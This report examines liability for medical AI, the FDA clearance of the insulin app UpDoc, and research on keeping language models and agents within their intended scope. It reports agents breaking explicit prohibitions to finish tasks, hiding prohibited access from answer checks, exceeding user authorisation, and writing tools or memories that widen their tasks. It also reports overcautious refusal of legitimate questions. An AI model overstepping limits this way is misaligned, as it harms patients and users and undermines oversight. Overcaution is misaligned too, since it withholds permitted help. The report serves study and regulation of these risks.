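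Responsibility could fall on the doctor who delegated the task, the hospital that gave the agent access to its records, the company that sold the agent, and perhaps the developer of the underlying model. Each can blame another. The doctor can argue that the task had nothing to do with dosing, and the hospital that it bought a note-taker. The company can argue that the hospital gave the agent too much access, and the developer that it never sold a medical product.

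Under AMA policy, developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment are best placed to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis and must accept it, according to Nashville Medical News' *AMA Advances New Principles to Put AI into Practice*. The policy also assigns liability to anyone who requires doctors to use AI. The developer of an agent sold for note-taking might dispute that the first principle applies, since the agent is not obviously an autonomous clinical system. But the developer chose to let the agent write and run its own programs, which makes the developer a better candidate for liability than a doctor who didn't know the program existed.

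### Should developers answer for the harm?

In October 2026, groups representing health care providers lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argued that these companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, a telehealth group, also called for holding manufacturers accountable (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

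In a brief described in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA assigned distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and health care organisations. But it argued that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control.

In *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, the physician Silvertooth (2026) warns that vendor contracts can assign responsibility to the clinician, and describes clicking "I agree" on an update to a tool she uses in her clinic. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* cites a brief in *JAMA Health Forum* that describes a "no-win" situation in which doctors must rely on opaque tools and still bear full accountability.

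One reply is that developers can't see everything that happens in a clinic. According to Medmarc, the FDA's discussion paper would not make the developer solely responsible for monitoring a device after sale, and also mentions health care institutions and payers. This is about monitoring rather than compensation, but a hospital may notice that a tool is failing its patients before the developer does, and it would be odd to excuse the hospital if it then did nothing.

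Developers can also point to the doctor's role as a check. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a device's risk depends partly on whether a qualified person reviews its output before anyone acts on it. Companies that want lighter requirements on the grounds that a doctor will catch mistakes will probably also argue that the doctor shares the blame for missing one. Providers can respond that a review is worth little if the doctor has no time for it or can't see how the software reached its answer.

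Both sides have an obvious financial interest. The FDA can require makers to test, label and monitor their devices, but it can't settle the whole dispute because state law mostly determines who pays an injured patient.

The providers' argument is strongest when a device fails at the task on its label, or when an agent does something that neither the doctor nor the hospital requested. The developer had the best chance to prevent either failure. The argument is weakest when a doctor knowingly ignores a clear warning. Making developers pay in that case too would give them a reason to block off-label uses that help patients, including children for whom no authorised product exists.

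## Can a general-purpose model be held to a narrow purpose by design?

A company can keep a product built on a general-purpose model to a narrow purpose by giving the model a small job and leaving the important decisions to other software. Telling the model to stick to its purpose is much less reliable. UpDoc, a prescription app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes, takes the first approach. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, and its maker calls it the first cleared software device to use large language models that talk to patients.

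### How UpDoc works

UpDoc has a website for clinicians, a phone app for patients, and cloud software that includes a conversational agent. With its clearance letter, the FDA (2025) released a summary from the company that explains how they fit together:

1. The doctor chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rules for adjusting the dose. The doctor also decides how the app should respond to particular symptoms.
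2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, either by typing them in or by talking or chatting with the agent.
3. The cloud software calculates the next dose from the doctor's rules. Unless the doctor decides otherwise, it can't change the dose by more than 20% at a time.
4. The app tells the patient the new dose. If a reading is too low or too high, it may instead tell the patient to eat something sweet, contact the doctor or get medical help.

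UpDoc does not try to diagnose symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan covers, the app may change the dose, or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, the app always locks, so a patient who reports unexpected chest pain should get neither a higher dose nor a diagnosis from the model.

This design stops when something unexpected happens, but the lock can respond only to symptoms that the agent records. If a patient mentions feeling "a bit shaky" and the agent treats it as small talk, the lock won't help. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, identifies this kind of mistake as the main risk. The model is unlikely to invent a dose, because other software calculates it. But if a patient reports a glucose reading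 of 115 and the agent records 215, that software will calculate the dose for 215.

The fixed rules also control the dose but not the conversation. A patient could ask the agent about a rash, and the clearance documents do not describe how it would answer.

### The evidence for clearance

UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an app that also calculates insulin doses but has patients enter their data on a keypad. The FDA cleared d-Nav in February 2019 and later found that UpDoc had the same intended use. Its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists both as "Calculator, Drug Dose".

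The company tested UpDoc's software and cybersecurity, and checked whether patients and clinicians could use it without dangerous mistakes. The company's summary states, "No clinical testing was performed." FDA's own *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists both clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "Not applicable".

Adjusting insulin by fixed rules was not new, which makes this less alarming than it sounds. NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service in England on treatments, covers four studies of the predicate, including a randomised trial, in its briefing *d-Nav insulin management app for type 2 diabetes* (2022).

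UpDoc's founders had also run a trial at Stanford. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) compared a voice-based AI application with standard care in 32 adults. Patients who used the application took a median of 15 days to reach their best insulin dose, while those receiving standard care took more than 56. The application group also took their insulin more consistently. Neither clearance summary cites the trial. It ended in December 2022, about a year before news reports described UpDoc's use of GPT-4 and Google models, so its results may not apply to the current agent.

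The new part of UpDoc was a model that turns conversation into data for calculating a dose. The company may have measured how often the model gets the data wrong, but the public documents give no error rate.

### What the public record leaves out

The FDA's decision summary for UpDoc does not mention a language model. It refers to a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and to voice and text entry, terms that could also describe much older technology. On 10 June 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device with generative AI. The FDA had cleared UpDoc nearly six months earlier, but UpDoc did not announce the clearance until 25 June.

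Innolitics was not sure whether the announcement concerned the December clearance or a newer one. The law firm McGuireWoods and Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* both link it to the December clearance. The public documents do not identify the model, its version or its instructions.

These omissions make some sense to a regulator who starts from intended use, because UpDoc and d-Nav have the same purpose and talking to an agent is another way to fill in a form. FDA reviewers may also have seen far more detail in the confidential application. But if researchers discovered that a particular model often got spoken numbers wrong, they could not use these records to find the devices that contained it.

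The announcement by UpDoc (2026) also describes a broader product than the clearance documents do:

| Company announcement | Clearance documents |
|---|---|
| Uses patient-facing large language models | Describe a conversational agent without naming the technology |
| Adjusts medications within limits approved by a physician | Cover insulin instructions under a doctor's plan |
| Facilitates lab orders and documents its actions in the patient's health record | Do not mention lab orders; clinicians can open the website from the health record |
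| Follows a "landmark clinical trial" | List no clinical testing |

These differences don't show that UpDoc is breaking the law, since some of the extra functions may be administrative and so fall outside device law. But someone who read only the announcement could easily think the FDA had evaluated all of them.

The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan. (The decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five.) Under the plan, the company may:

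- adjust default settings and definitions, including which symptoms the system recognises
- add newly approved insulins
- add dosing features, such as counting carbohydrates
- improve the interface, for example by adding Spanish
- offer new ways to enter the same data

Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same data always produce the same dose. Data from a new source must exactly match what a patient would have entered by hand. These conditions are strict, but they mostly protect the dose calculation. Neither summary mentions replacing the language model, although a new model could interpret patients' words differently.

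Steptoe concludes that UpDoc got FDA clearance "by keeping the model away from the decisions", and expects later companies to let their models make a little more of the decision with each product. The 510(k) route could make this easier, since a newly cleared device can become the predicate for the next one.

### Do models stay on task when told to?

Many companies restrict a model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, each with one purpose, such as answering bank customers' questions or scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant should do and what it must refuse.

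The researchers gave each assistant relevant questions as well as 3,351 unrelated exam questions, on subjects from physics to clinical knowledge. They then reworded the unrelated questions to look relevant. In all, they tested 20 models that anyone can download and six that companies offer only as a service. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Relevant questions accepted | Unrelated questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
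|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best models did very well, and newer ones may do even better. But GPT-4o mini achieved its high refusal rates partly by refusing more than a third of the questions it was supposed to answer. Answering one out-of-scope question could also make a model more likely to answer others. When Llama-3.3 played a human resources assistant, it refused 69% of the disguised questions at first, but only 3% after it had already answered one.

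Adding a reminder to follow the system prompt greatly helped some models. Llama-3.3 went from refusing 4% of disguised questions to 85%, and it still accepted 98% of relevant ones. The same reminder raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals of disguised questions from 37% to 94%, but it also lowered acceptance of relevant questions from 97% to 57%. A company would have to test the reminder on its own model to know which result to expect.

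Most of these questions were obviously outside the assistant's purpose once the disguise was removed. A medical product may face a harder problem, because the forbidden request can be very close to the permitted one. An AI note-taker has to understand a doctor's reasoning about a diagnosis without adding its own. Accuracy tests won't reveal this failure, since the added diagnosis may be correct. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore treats out-of-scope advice as something to test for even when it is technically right. *RESPECT*, a study of a chatbot that answers questions about consent forms for clinical research, similarly proposes measuring "appropriate refusal" as well as accuracy.

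More recent experiments in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) also give reason for caution. They tested models that help patients through medical procedures. The researchers told the models not to assume facts they couldn't observe about a patient, and not to move on until the patient had finished the current step. This improved the results, but the models still erred on an average of 47.5% of questions. Even the best combination of model and background information had an error rate of 28.1%.

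### Agents under pressure to finish

An agent can also exceed its purpose through its actions. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 computer security tasks that they could complete only by doing something their instructions prohibited. In one task, the agent had to check whether an ordinary account could read a restricted helpdesk ticket, but was not allowed to change who owned the ticket. The correct response was to try the permitted methods and then stop.

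The agents broke the rules in 558 of 1,440 runs, or 39%. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within its limits in 70% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 34%, although Opus was more capable without the restrictions. Trinity Large Thinking stayed within its limits most often, in 87% of runs, but it could complete only 12% of the tasks even without restrictions, so its compliance may partly reflect a lack of ability.

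The researchers compared a casual message with a formal document containing numbered rules and found no consistent difference. They concluded that formal wording "is not an enforcement mechanism".

In 46 runs, the agent obtained the secret information by prohibited means but didn't submit it. Anyone who checked only the final answer would have missed these violations. Similarly, a doctor might approve a good clinical note without knowing that the agent that wrote it had opened records it was supposed to leave alone.

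These rates probably overstate how often agents would break rules in ordinary work, where there is usually a permitted way to finish. The AI judge that identified most of the violations was also too strict. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated rates of 77% for Opus and 38% for Sonnet. The tasks were all about web security, and the agents may have suspected they were being tested. Still, the agents broke the rules because they were trying to finish the job, not because anyone was trying to trick them.

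### Which restrictions remove an ability?

Instructions discourage a model from using an ability but leave the ability in place, as Weissman and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 also showed. Other restrictions go further, at different costs:

| Restriction | Effect on unwanted abilities | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The model keeps them but uses them less | Some refusals of legitimate requests |
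| Retraining | The model refuses more consistently, but may keep them | New training and testing for each model |
| Filters | The model keeps them, but the product blocks many of the results | Some harmless messages blocked |
| Fixed logic | The model can't make the decision assigned to other software | No help in cases nobody planned for |
| Limited tools | The model can't take certain actions, but can still talk about them | Fewer tasks completed without a person |

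Retraining can keep a model to a narrow purpose much better than instructions can. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on small models. In one comparison, models with only a system prompt refused 28% of unrelated requests, while models trained with Circuit Breakers, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of unwanted requests, refused 96%. These requests were of kinds the researchers had not used in training. When the researchers had a wide variety of unwanted requests to train on, training the model on examples of good answers and refusals worked best.

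A model that refuses to use an ability can still have it. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general capabilities of a model adapted to a medical task conflict with EU medical device law, under which the maker is expected to define and estimate the product's risks. Passing a refusal test shows only that the model refused the requests in that test.

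Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs or outputs. *Fence* (2026) found that small, specialised filters detected off-topic requests in financial applications more accurately than filters based on large models, and cost less.

Woebot Health combined filters with instructions in a mental health chatbot. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes one filter that removed messages suggesting a risk of self-harm or violence and another that redirected off-topic messages. The instructions barred the model from diagnosing or giving medical advice. Further checks screened the model's replies, and users never interacted with it directly.

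In a two-week trial in 2023, 81 people used this generative version and 79 used one that followed fixed rules. The researchers reviewed all 2,207 of the model's replies and found none that violated their restrictions. Users were about equally satisfied with both versions, but the generative one described their problems back to them much more accurately (98% against 69%). The model therefore kept some of its usefulness under the restrictions.

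The result is encouraging but limited. The company reviewed its own product, which performed only a few exercises. No failures in 2,207 replies is also statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 700, which would matter in an app with millions of conversations.

Stricter filters can block a lot of harmless conversation. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) tested a filter for mental health chatbots, using prompts designed to reveal excessive refusals. After the researchers revised the filter's rules and instructions, the share of cases it blocked rose from 6% to 16%. Most of the increase came from cases the filter could not interpret, which it blocked by default. The clinicians involved kept that default after learning how much it increased blocking.

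UpDoc's lock is a similar choice. It prevents the app from raising a dose when something unexpected is wrong, but a patient with a new and harmless symptom may have to seek medical attention before getting further instructions. A more flexible model might recognise that the symptom was harmless, but the company would have to let it make the medical judgments that the design was meant to prevent. Some patients may turn to a general chatbot instead, as participants in the AI Airlock workshop feared.

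For dosing, UpDoc's approach is the most convincing of these, because a doctor can write the rules in advance and a computer can follow them exactly. It would be much harder to apply to a product that suggests diagnoses, since nobody can write a fixed rule for every combination of symptoms. If the product depends on the model's judgment, it must rely more on instructions and filters to keep the model within its intended purpose, and the evidence that these work is weaker.

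Limiting an agent's tools can prevent some harm. A medical agent with no connection to the pharmacy can't send a prescription, whatever it concludes about the patient. But this depends on each tool having a narrow function. If one of the tools lets the agent write and run its own programs, the company no longer has a fixed list of what the agent can do, and must instead restrict which records and systems those programs can reach.

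## How can an AI agent widen its own task?

An AI agent can widen its task by writing code for a function it lacks, saving that code for later, connecting outside software, delegating to other agents, adding goals of its own, or changing its memory and instructions. Researchers have demonstrated versions of all six, mostly in test environments. There is much less evidence about health products that patients and doctors use.

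### The agent loop

An ordinary chatbot answers a message and stops, whereas an agent works in a loop. If a doctor asks a note-taking agent to finish a clinical note, the loop might go like this:

1. The doctor's request becomes the goal. The model receives it together with the maker's standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model makes a plan, such as summarising the consultation and then adding recent test results.
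3. It writes a tool call, which is a command such as a search for the patient's blood tests. A surrounding program, often called a harness, carries out the command.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation, where the model can read it.
5. The model revises its plan. If a kidney test is missing, it may look elsewhere in the record. It then makes another tool call, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer.

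Some tool calls only read information, while others change something. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents that work with medical records, agents can read laboratory results and clinical notes, but they can also create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients.

The doctor sets the goal but usually doesn't see the agent change its plan. A new step may look sensible given the last result but still be well outside the original task.

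### Writing code for a missing function

Many medical agents choose from a fixed set of tools that engineers built for them. An agent that can write and run code is much less limited, because code "turns a closed tool menu into an open action space" (*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, 2026).

Recent models write their own programs readily. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents a command line, a folder for their files and very few ready-made tools. GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one program in 89 of 105 desktop computing tasks. It wrote 776 programs in total and reused 192 of them.

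One agent had to find records of medical visits in 2024 among the files on a computer. It wrote a program that combined the image files into a single picture, then read the information from that picture instead of opening the images one at a time. Few people would object to this program, but the same ability would let a note-taking agent write a dose calculator.

A maker that withholds coding tools may end up with a noticeably less useful agent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol not to change files by command, its average score fell from 67.9% to 55.5%.

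### Saving the code as a tool

An agent may also keep a program that goes beyond the agent's intended scope. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "capability creep" and gives the example of a customer service agent that writes itself a tool for sending bulk email. A hospital's appointment assistant might write a program to message one patient, save the program, and later use it to send advice to hundreds.

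Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide a medical demonstration in *MedRSI*. They started with a general-purpose software agent that had no medical tools and ran on GPT-4o, an older model. The agent had to diagnose glaucoma from photographs of the eye and heart disease from three-dimensional ultrasound images.

After each round, the system reviewed its mistakes, giving more weight to those most likely to harm a patient, and built tools to prevent them. For glaucoma, it could train a model to outline two parts of the optic nerve and then write code to compare their sizes.

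The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sick people an agent identifies and the share of healthy people it clears. Guessing would score 50%. Over 20 rounds, the agent's score rose from 56.2% to 94.1% on glaucoma and from 56.5% to 82.3% on heart disease. It scored slightly higher than an agent that experts built by hand for the same tasks. The heart disease test included only 19 people, so that result is less certain than it looks.

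MedRSI kept a new tool only if it improved the average result across three later groups of patients without making the remaining errors more harmful. The researchers had decided that the agent would expand and how it would test its tools, but not which tools it would build.

Most agents have no such trial period. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) points out that most research on saved skills has aimed to make them more useful. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what can go wrong by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to create a tool. The second was similar, but careless reuse of the tool could cause a security problem.

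Eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks. Some of the tools were faulty from the start, while in other cases the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 56%, but it was also the judge. Newer models may well do better.

In another example, an agent wrote a program to remove personal details from customer data and later reused it on medical records. The program left in ages and postcodes, which can help someone identify a patient. The program worked as written, but medical records needed a different one.

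### Connecting outside software

An agent can also gain abilities by using code that others have written. Some agents search public code repositories as soon as they identify a gap in their abilities, according to *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025).

Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues built ToolMaker, a system that turns published research code into tools (*LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, 2025). A person gives it a one-sentence task, a link to the code and an example input. ToolMaker, which ran on GPT-4o, then installs the software, writes a program to operate it, tries the program on the example and fixes it until the result looks right.

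ToolMaker produced correct tools for 12 of 15 tasks, most of them medical, at an average cost of 94 cents. One task was to train a model that predicts a biomarker from images of tissue slides. ToolMaker worked out that it first had to convert the images into a form the model could use, and it went through nine rounds of repair before finishing.

In one of the three failures, a tool for analysing proteins worked on two test inputs but failed on a third, which contained a symbol that was not in the example. A clinical tool that an agent builds for one patient could similarly work for that patient but fail for the next. Wölflein and colleagues say that high-stakes uses would need further validation and expert oversight.

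People chose the tasks and the code in that experiment. An agent that searches for code by itself must also judge whether the code is safe. Shao and colleagues tested six models on this by hiding malicious code in copies of popular software projects. The best model rejected only 7% of the samples. When instructed to check for safety first, it rejected 69%.

### Delegating to other agents

An agent that lacks an ability may be able to call another agent that has it. For example, a hospital's discharge agent that can read records but can't prescribe may be able to get a dose changed if it can send requests to a pharmacy agent that does prescribe.

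*STELLA* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a biomedical research system with four agents: a manager, a developer, a critic and a tool creator. In one example, a researcher asks why some tumours become resistant to chemotherapy and how to reverse that resistance. The critic judges the first analysis too descriptive to act on, so the manager has the tool creator build a program that predicts the effects of altering particular genes. The researcher set the goal, but the agents decided that reaching it required a new tool.

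STELLA's accuracy on 50 difficult biomedical questions rose from 14% to 26% as it made more attempts. That is about six more correct answers with nine times as many trials, so it is hard to tell how much the system had learned.

Delegation does not always help. When Lu and colleagues gave their main agent a planner and a checker to call on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score hardly changed, but its median number of steps rose from 101 to 151. Unsafe practices can also spread from one agent to another, and the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists research in which this happened in a live setting.

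### Adding sub-goals

An agent can exceed its assignment by doing more than necessary with the tools it already has. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) describes a simulated hospital system in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to report two of a patient's blood sugar measurements. Its answer contained only those two results, but it had requested the whole record and so also received the patient's national identity number and home address. It could have requested just the two values.

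*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents widen their own tasks. The study gave seven models, including DeepSeek-v4-Pro and GLM-5.2, 720 requests in eight fields, one of them health care. For precise requests, the models called almost exactly the tools they needed. For vague requests, they called 2.7 times as many.

The standard was strict, because anything beyond the user's literal words counted as excess. Human reviewers considered 71% of the extra calls unwanted and 12% welcome. Asking the models to justify each call slightly increased the excess, but telling them to remove unjustified calls reduced it.

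In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents' actions as well as their access to data. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks, 26 of them in health care. In one task, a user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent found the answer, but it also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

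An agent could complete every task without overstepping, but the test environment did not stop it from doing so. The researchers ran four models with three harnesses and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of them:

| Model | Runs that exceeded authorisation | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 95.1% |
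| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 94.8% |

More reasoning made almost no difference overall to how often agents overstepped. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or an inconvenient approved procedure, caused more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in the agent's materials (17.6%). This matters for hospitals because vague instructions and inconvenient procedures are common there.

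Agents that asked the user a question before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. But in 68% of the runs where an agent both overstepped and asked a question, it asked only after its first unauthorised action, so the difference alone doesn't show that agents should ask more often.

These rates probably differ from those in everyday use, because the researchers built each task around a source of pressure. They may also have missed some overstepping, since they checked only for actions specified in advance and limited each run to about five minutes.

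Stating what the user has authorised can help keep an agent from widening its task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code, a programming agent, never exceeded the scope of harmless requests when the prompt included such a statement, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. The agents in ScopeBench, however, often broke explicit rules when they had no permitted way to finish.

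### Changing its own memory or instructions

Some agents keep notes on past tasks and read them before starting new ones. A triage assistant might record that patients gave it high ratings for reassuring them, and then start reassuring patients who need an ambulance.

Shao and colleagues tested something close to this with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each of which gave the agent memories of past experiences to read. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a person with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Seven models, including GPT-5, gave unsafe responses in 71.8% of cases on average, but in none without the memories. Telling the models to treat the memories only as references lowered the rate to 51.4%.

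The researchers chose these memories to mislead, so the figures don't show how often an agent would mislead itself. In a longer simulation, though, a customer service agent built its own memory. It behaved safely for more than 50 rounds, then gave an undeserved refund and received a high rating for it. After that, it granted refunds much too freely.

Memory can also weaken an agent's refusals. At first, a programming agent based on Qwen3-Coder refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After it had saved strategies from ordinary software repairs, it refused 54.4%.

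An agent may also be able to edit its standing instructions, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that such an agent could drift from its original objective. If a maker states a medical product's purpose in instructions that the agent can edit, the agent can change the purpose it follows.

### What happens outside the laboratory

*Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents published between 2022 and July 2026. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, existing patient data or small expert assessments. Scientists have gone further with an agent system called OriGene, which proposed drug targets that they then confirmed in patient-derived models, according to *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025). But OriGene was used for drug research, and MedRSI's results also come from research data, so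 neither shows what happens when an agent widens its own task while treating someone.

Even tests that involve medical records can be less realistic than they seem. Some of MedAgentBench's 300 clinical tasks require the agent to place an order. The benchmark checks the order's format and returns a success message, but it never sends the order to the record system, as *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) explains. The agent therefore never has to deal with the consequences of its orders.

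Authorised products can be much more restricted than these research systems. UpDoc's agent, for example, cannot create its own method for calculating a dose.

General-purpose agents are a more immediate concern. Zhang, Li and colleagues collected documented cases which suggest that agents exceed their instructions in ordinary use, though the cases don't show how often. A hospital employee who gives such an agent access to patient files could bring the same behaviour into a clinic without the hospital buying a medical product.

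### Who could have prevented it?

The maker can prevent some kinds of expansion by withholding a tool, and the hospital can prevent others by withholding access:

| Route | What the maker could withhold | What the hospital could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | A tool for running it | Records the code would use |
| Saving code | Storage that lasts beyond one task | Shared folders |
| Connecting outside software | Permission to install it | Internet access |
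| Delegating | A way to contact other agents | Accounts on other systems |
| Adding sub-goals | Tools the product never needs | Records the product never needs |
| Changing memory or instructions | Lasting memory and permission to edit instructions | Usually nothing |

It is easiest to prevent an agent from widening its task when doing so would require something the product doesn't need. A note-taker doesn't need to install software, so its maker can leave that ability out. If the maker includes it anyway, the hospital can still block the agent's internet access.

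Overstepping is harder to prevent when the agent does it with a tool it needs. In the blood sugar example, the hospital could have hidden addresses and identity numbers from the agent, but it could not have removed the search function. Broad limits may not achieve much either. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave models a list of exactly the tools that each request required, the excess tool use disappeared and the models still made 95% of the necessary calls. When the list included extra tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. Some notes may require the patient's medication history while others don't, but a hospital usually sets permissions once for all patients, so it can't supply an exact list for every request.

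Sometimes nobody could have prevented the expansion beforehand without disabling the product. A note-taker has to read test results and write text, and those two abilities are enough for it to put an unrequested diagnosis or a changed dose in a draft. The first person who can stop that mistake may be the doctor who reads the draft. The customer service agent's behaviour changed after one misleading experience, which nobody could have identified in advance.

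## Is an agent that builds a new tool still the device that was authorised?

If an agent builds and keeps a new tool that does something medically important outside its authorisation, it is probably no longer the device that the regulator authorised. US and EU rules require the manufacturer to assess such a change, and often to get approval before selling the changed product. But the rules are written for changes that a company plans, and it is much less clear who has to act when the agent makes the change and nobody at the company knows.

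### When a change needs a new 510(k)

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the maker of a 510(k) device must submit a new 510(k) for a major change in intended use or a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The duty arises when the device is "about to be significantly changed or modified", so the maker must get clearance before it sells the new version. Another provision of the CFR requires data showing that the maker has considered the effects of the change.

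A change can require a new 510(k) even if the intended use stays the same. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) says that adding a new disease or patient group to the indications will probably require one. In its example, a device's instructions first tell patients to use it when they have symptoms, then change to tell people without symptoms to use it every day. The device is now for prevention and for a healthier group. Moving from responding to low blood sugar to predicting it is a similar change.

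According to the guidance, the FDA may look beyond the label when deciding whether an existing device's intended use has changed, which it can't do when clearing a new device.

For software, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) asks four main questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity?
2. Does it only return the software to its cleared specification?
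3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or require a new safeguard against such harm?
4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the intended use?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the maker usually only has to document the change. If the answer to the third or fourth is yes, the maker probably has to file a new 510(k). For example, a company might add a measurement to a monitor that records electrical activity in the brain. The monitor's purpose stays the same, but an error in the new calculation could lead to a misdiagnosis, so the company must file a new 510(k).

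If a maker's risk assessment shows that a change could have a significant effect, for better or worse, the maker must file with the FDA even if test results are good. It must also compare each new version with the last one the FDA cleared. Otherwise, it could transform a device through many small updates without ever filing. An agent that adds one small tool a week would raise the same problem.

### When a specific use falls within a general one

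The maker of a flexible product may argue that a new use is just an instance of the general use on its label. The FDA addressed this argument in FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998), which explains when a device with a specific use can be substantially equivalent to one with a general use. These are some of its examples:

| General use | Specific use | Substantially equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
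| Ultrasound for evaluating soft tissue | Distinguishing small structures such as tendons and nerves | Yes |
| Ultrasound for evaluating soft tissue | Helping to tell benign from malignant breast lesions | No |
| Blood test for a stomach bacterium in ulcer patients | The same test in children with ulcers | Yes |
| Measuring a clotting factor in people who may lack it | Using the measurement to predict strokes | No |

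The clotting test measured the same substance for both uses. But using it to predict strokes would extend it from people with a rare disorder to many adults without symptoms, and a positive result could lead to invasive procedures. The FDA also found little published evidence for the new use.

The guidance lists seven factors but sets no firm rule. The factors include new risks, the effect on public health, existing medical knowledge, and whether the evidence for the general use also applies to the specific one. If the FDA finds that a device is not substantially equivalent, it goes into Class III, and the maker needs premarket approval unless the agency puts it in a lower class.

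These factors make it hard to argue that a clearance for handling glucose data covers every useful calculation with that data. A chart of last week's readings shows a patient what happened, but the patient may use a forecast for tonight to decide whether to eat before bed. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the 1998 guidance does not directly settle whether a specific use falls within an existing clearance, although its criteria can help.

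### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

Section 515C of the U.S. device statute requires a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to describe "planned changes", and the device must be safe and effective without any of them. A company therefore can't get an inadequate product cleared by promising to fix it later.

The FDA reissued its advice for AI devices in August 2025, as FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts:

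- The description of modifications lists each change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects. It also states whether people or software will make the change, how often, and whether it will apply everywhere or only to certain hospitals or patients.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, test each change and release it. It sets the results that a change must achieve before release.
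- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will control the risks.

An earlier version of the FDA guidance gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it catches nearly as many real emergencies as before. If the retrained model passes the specified tests, the maker can release it without a new submission.

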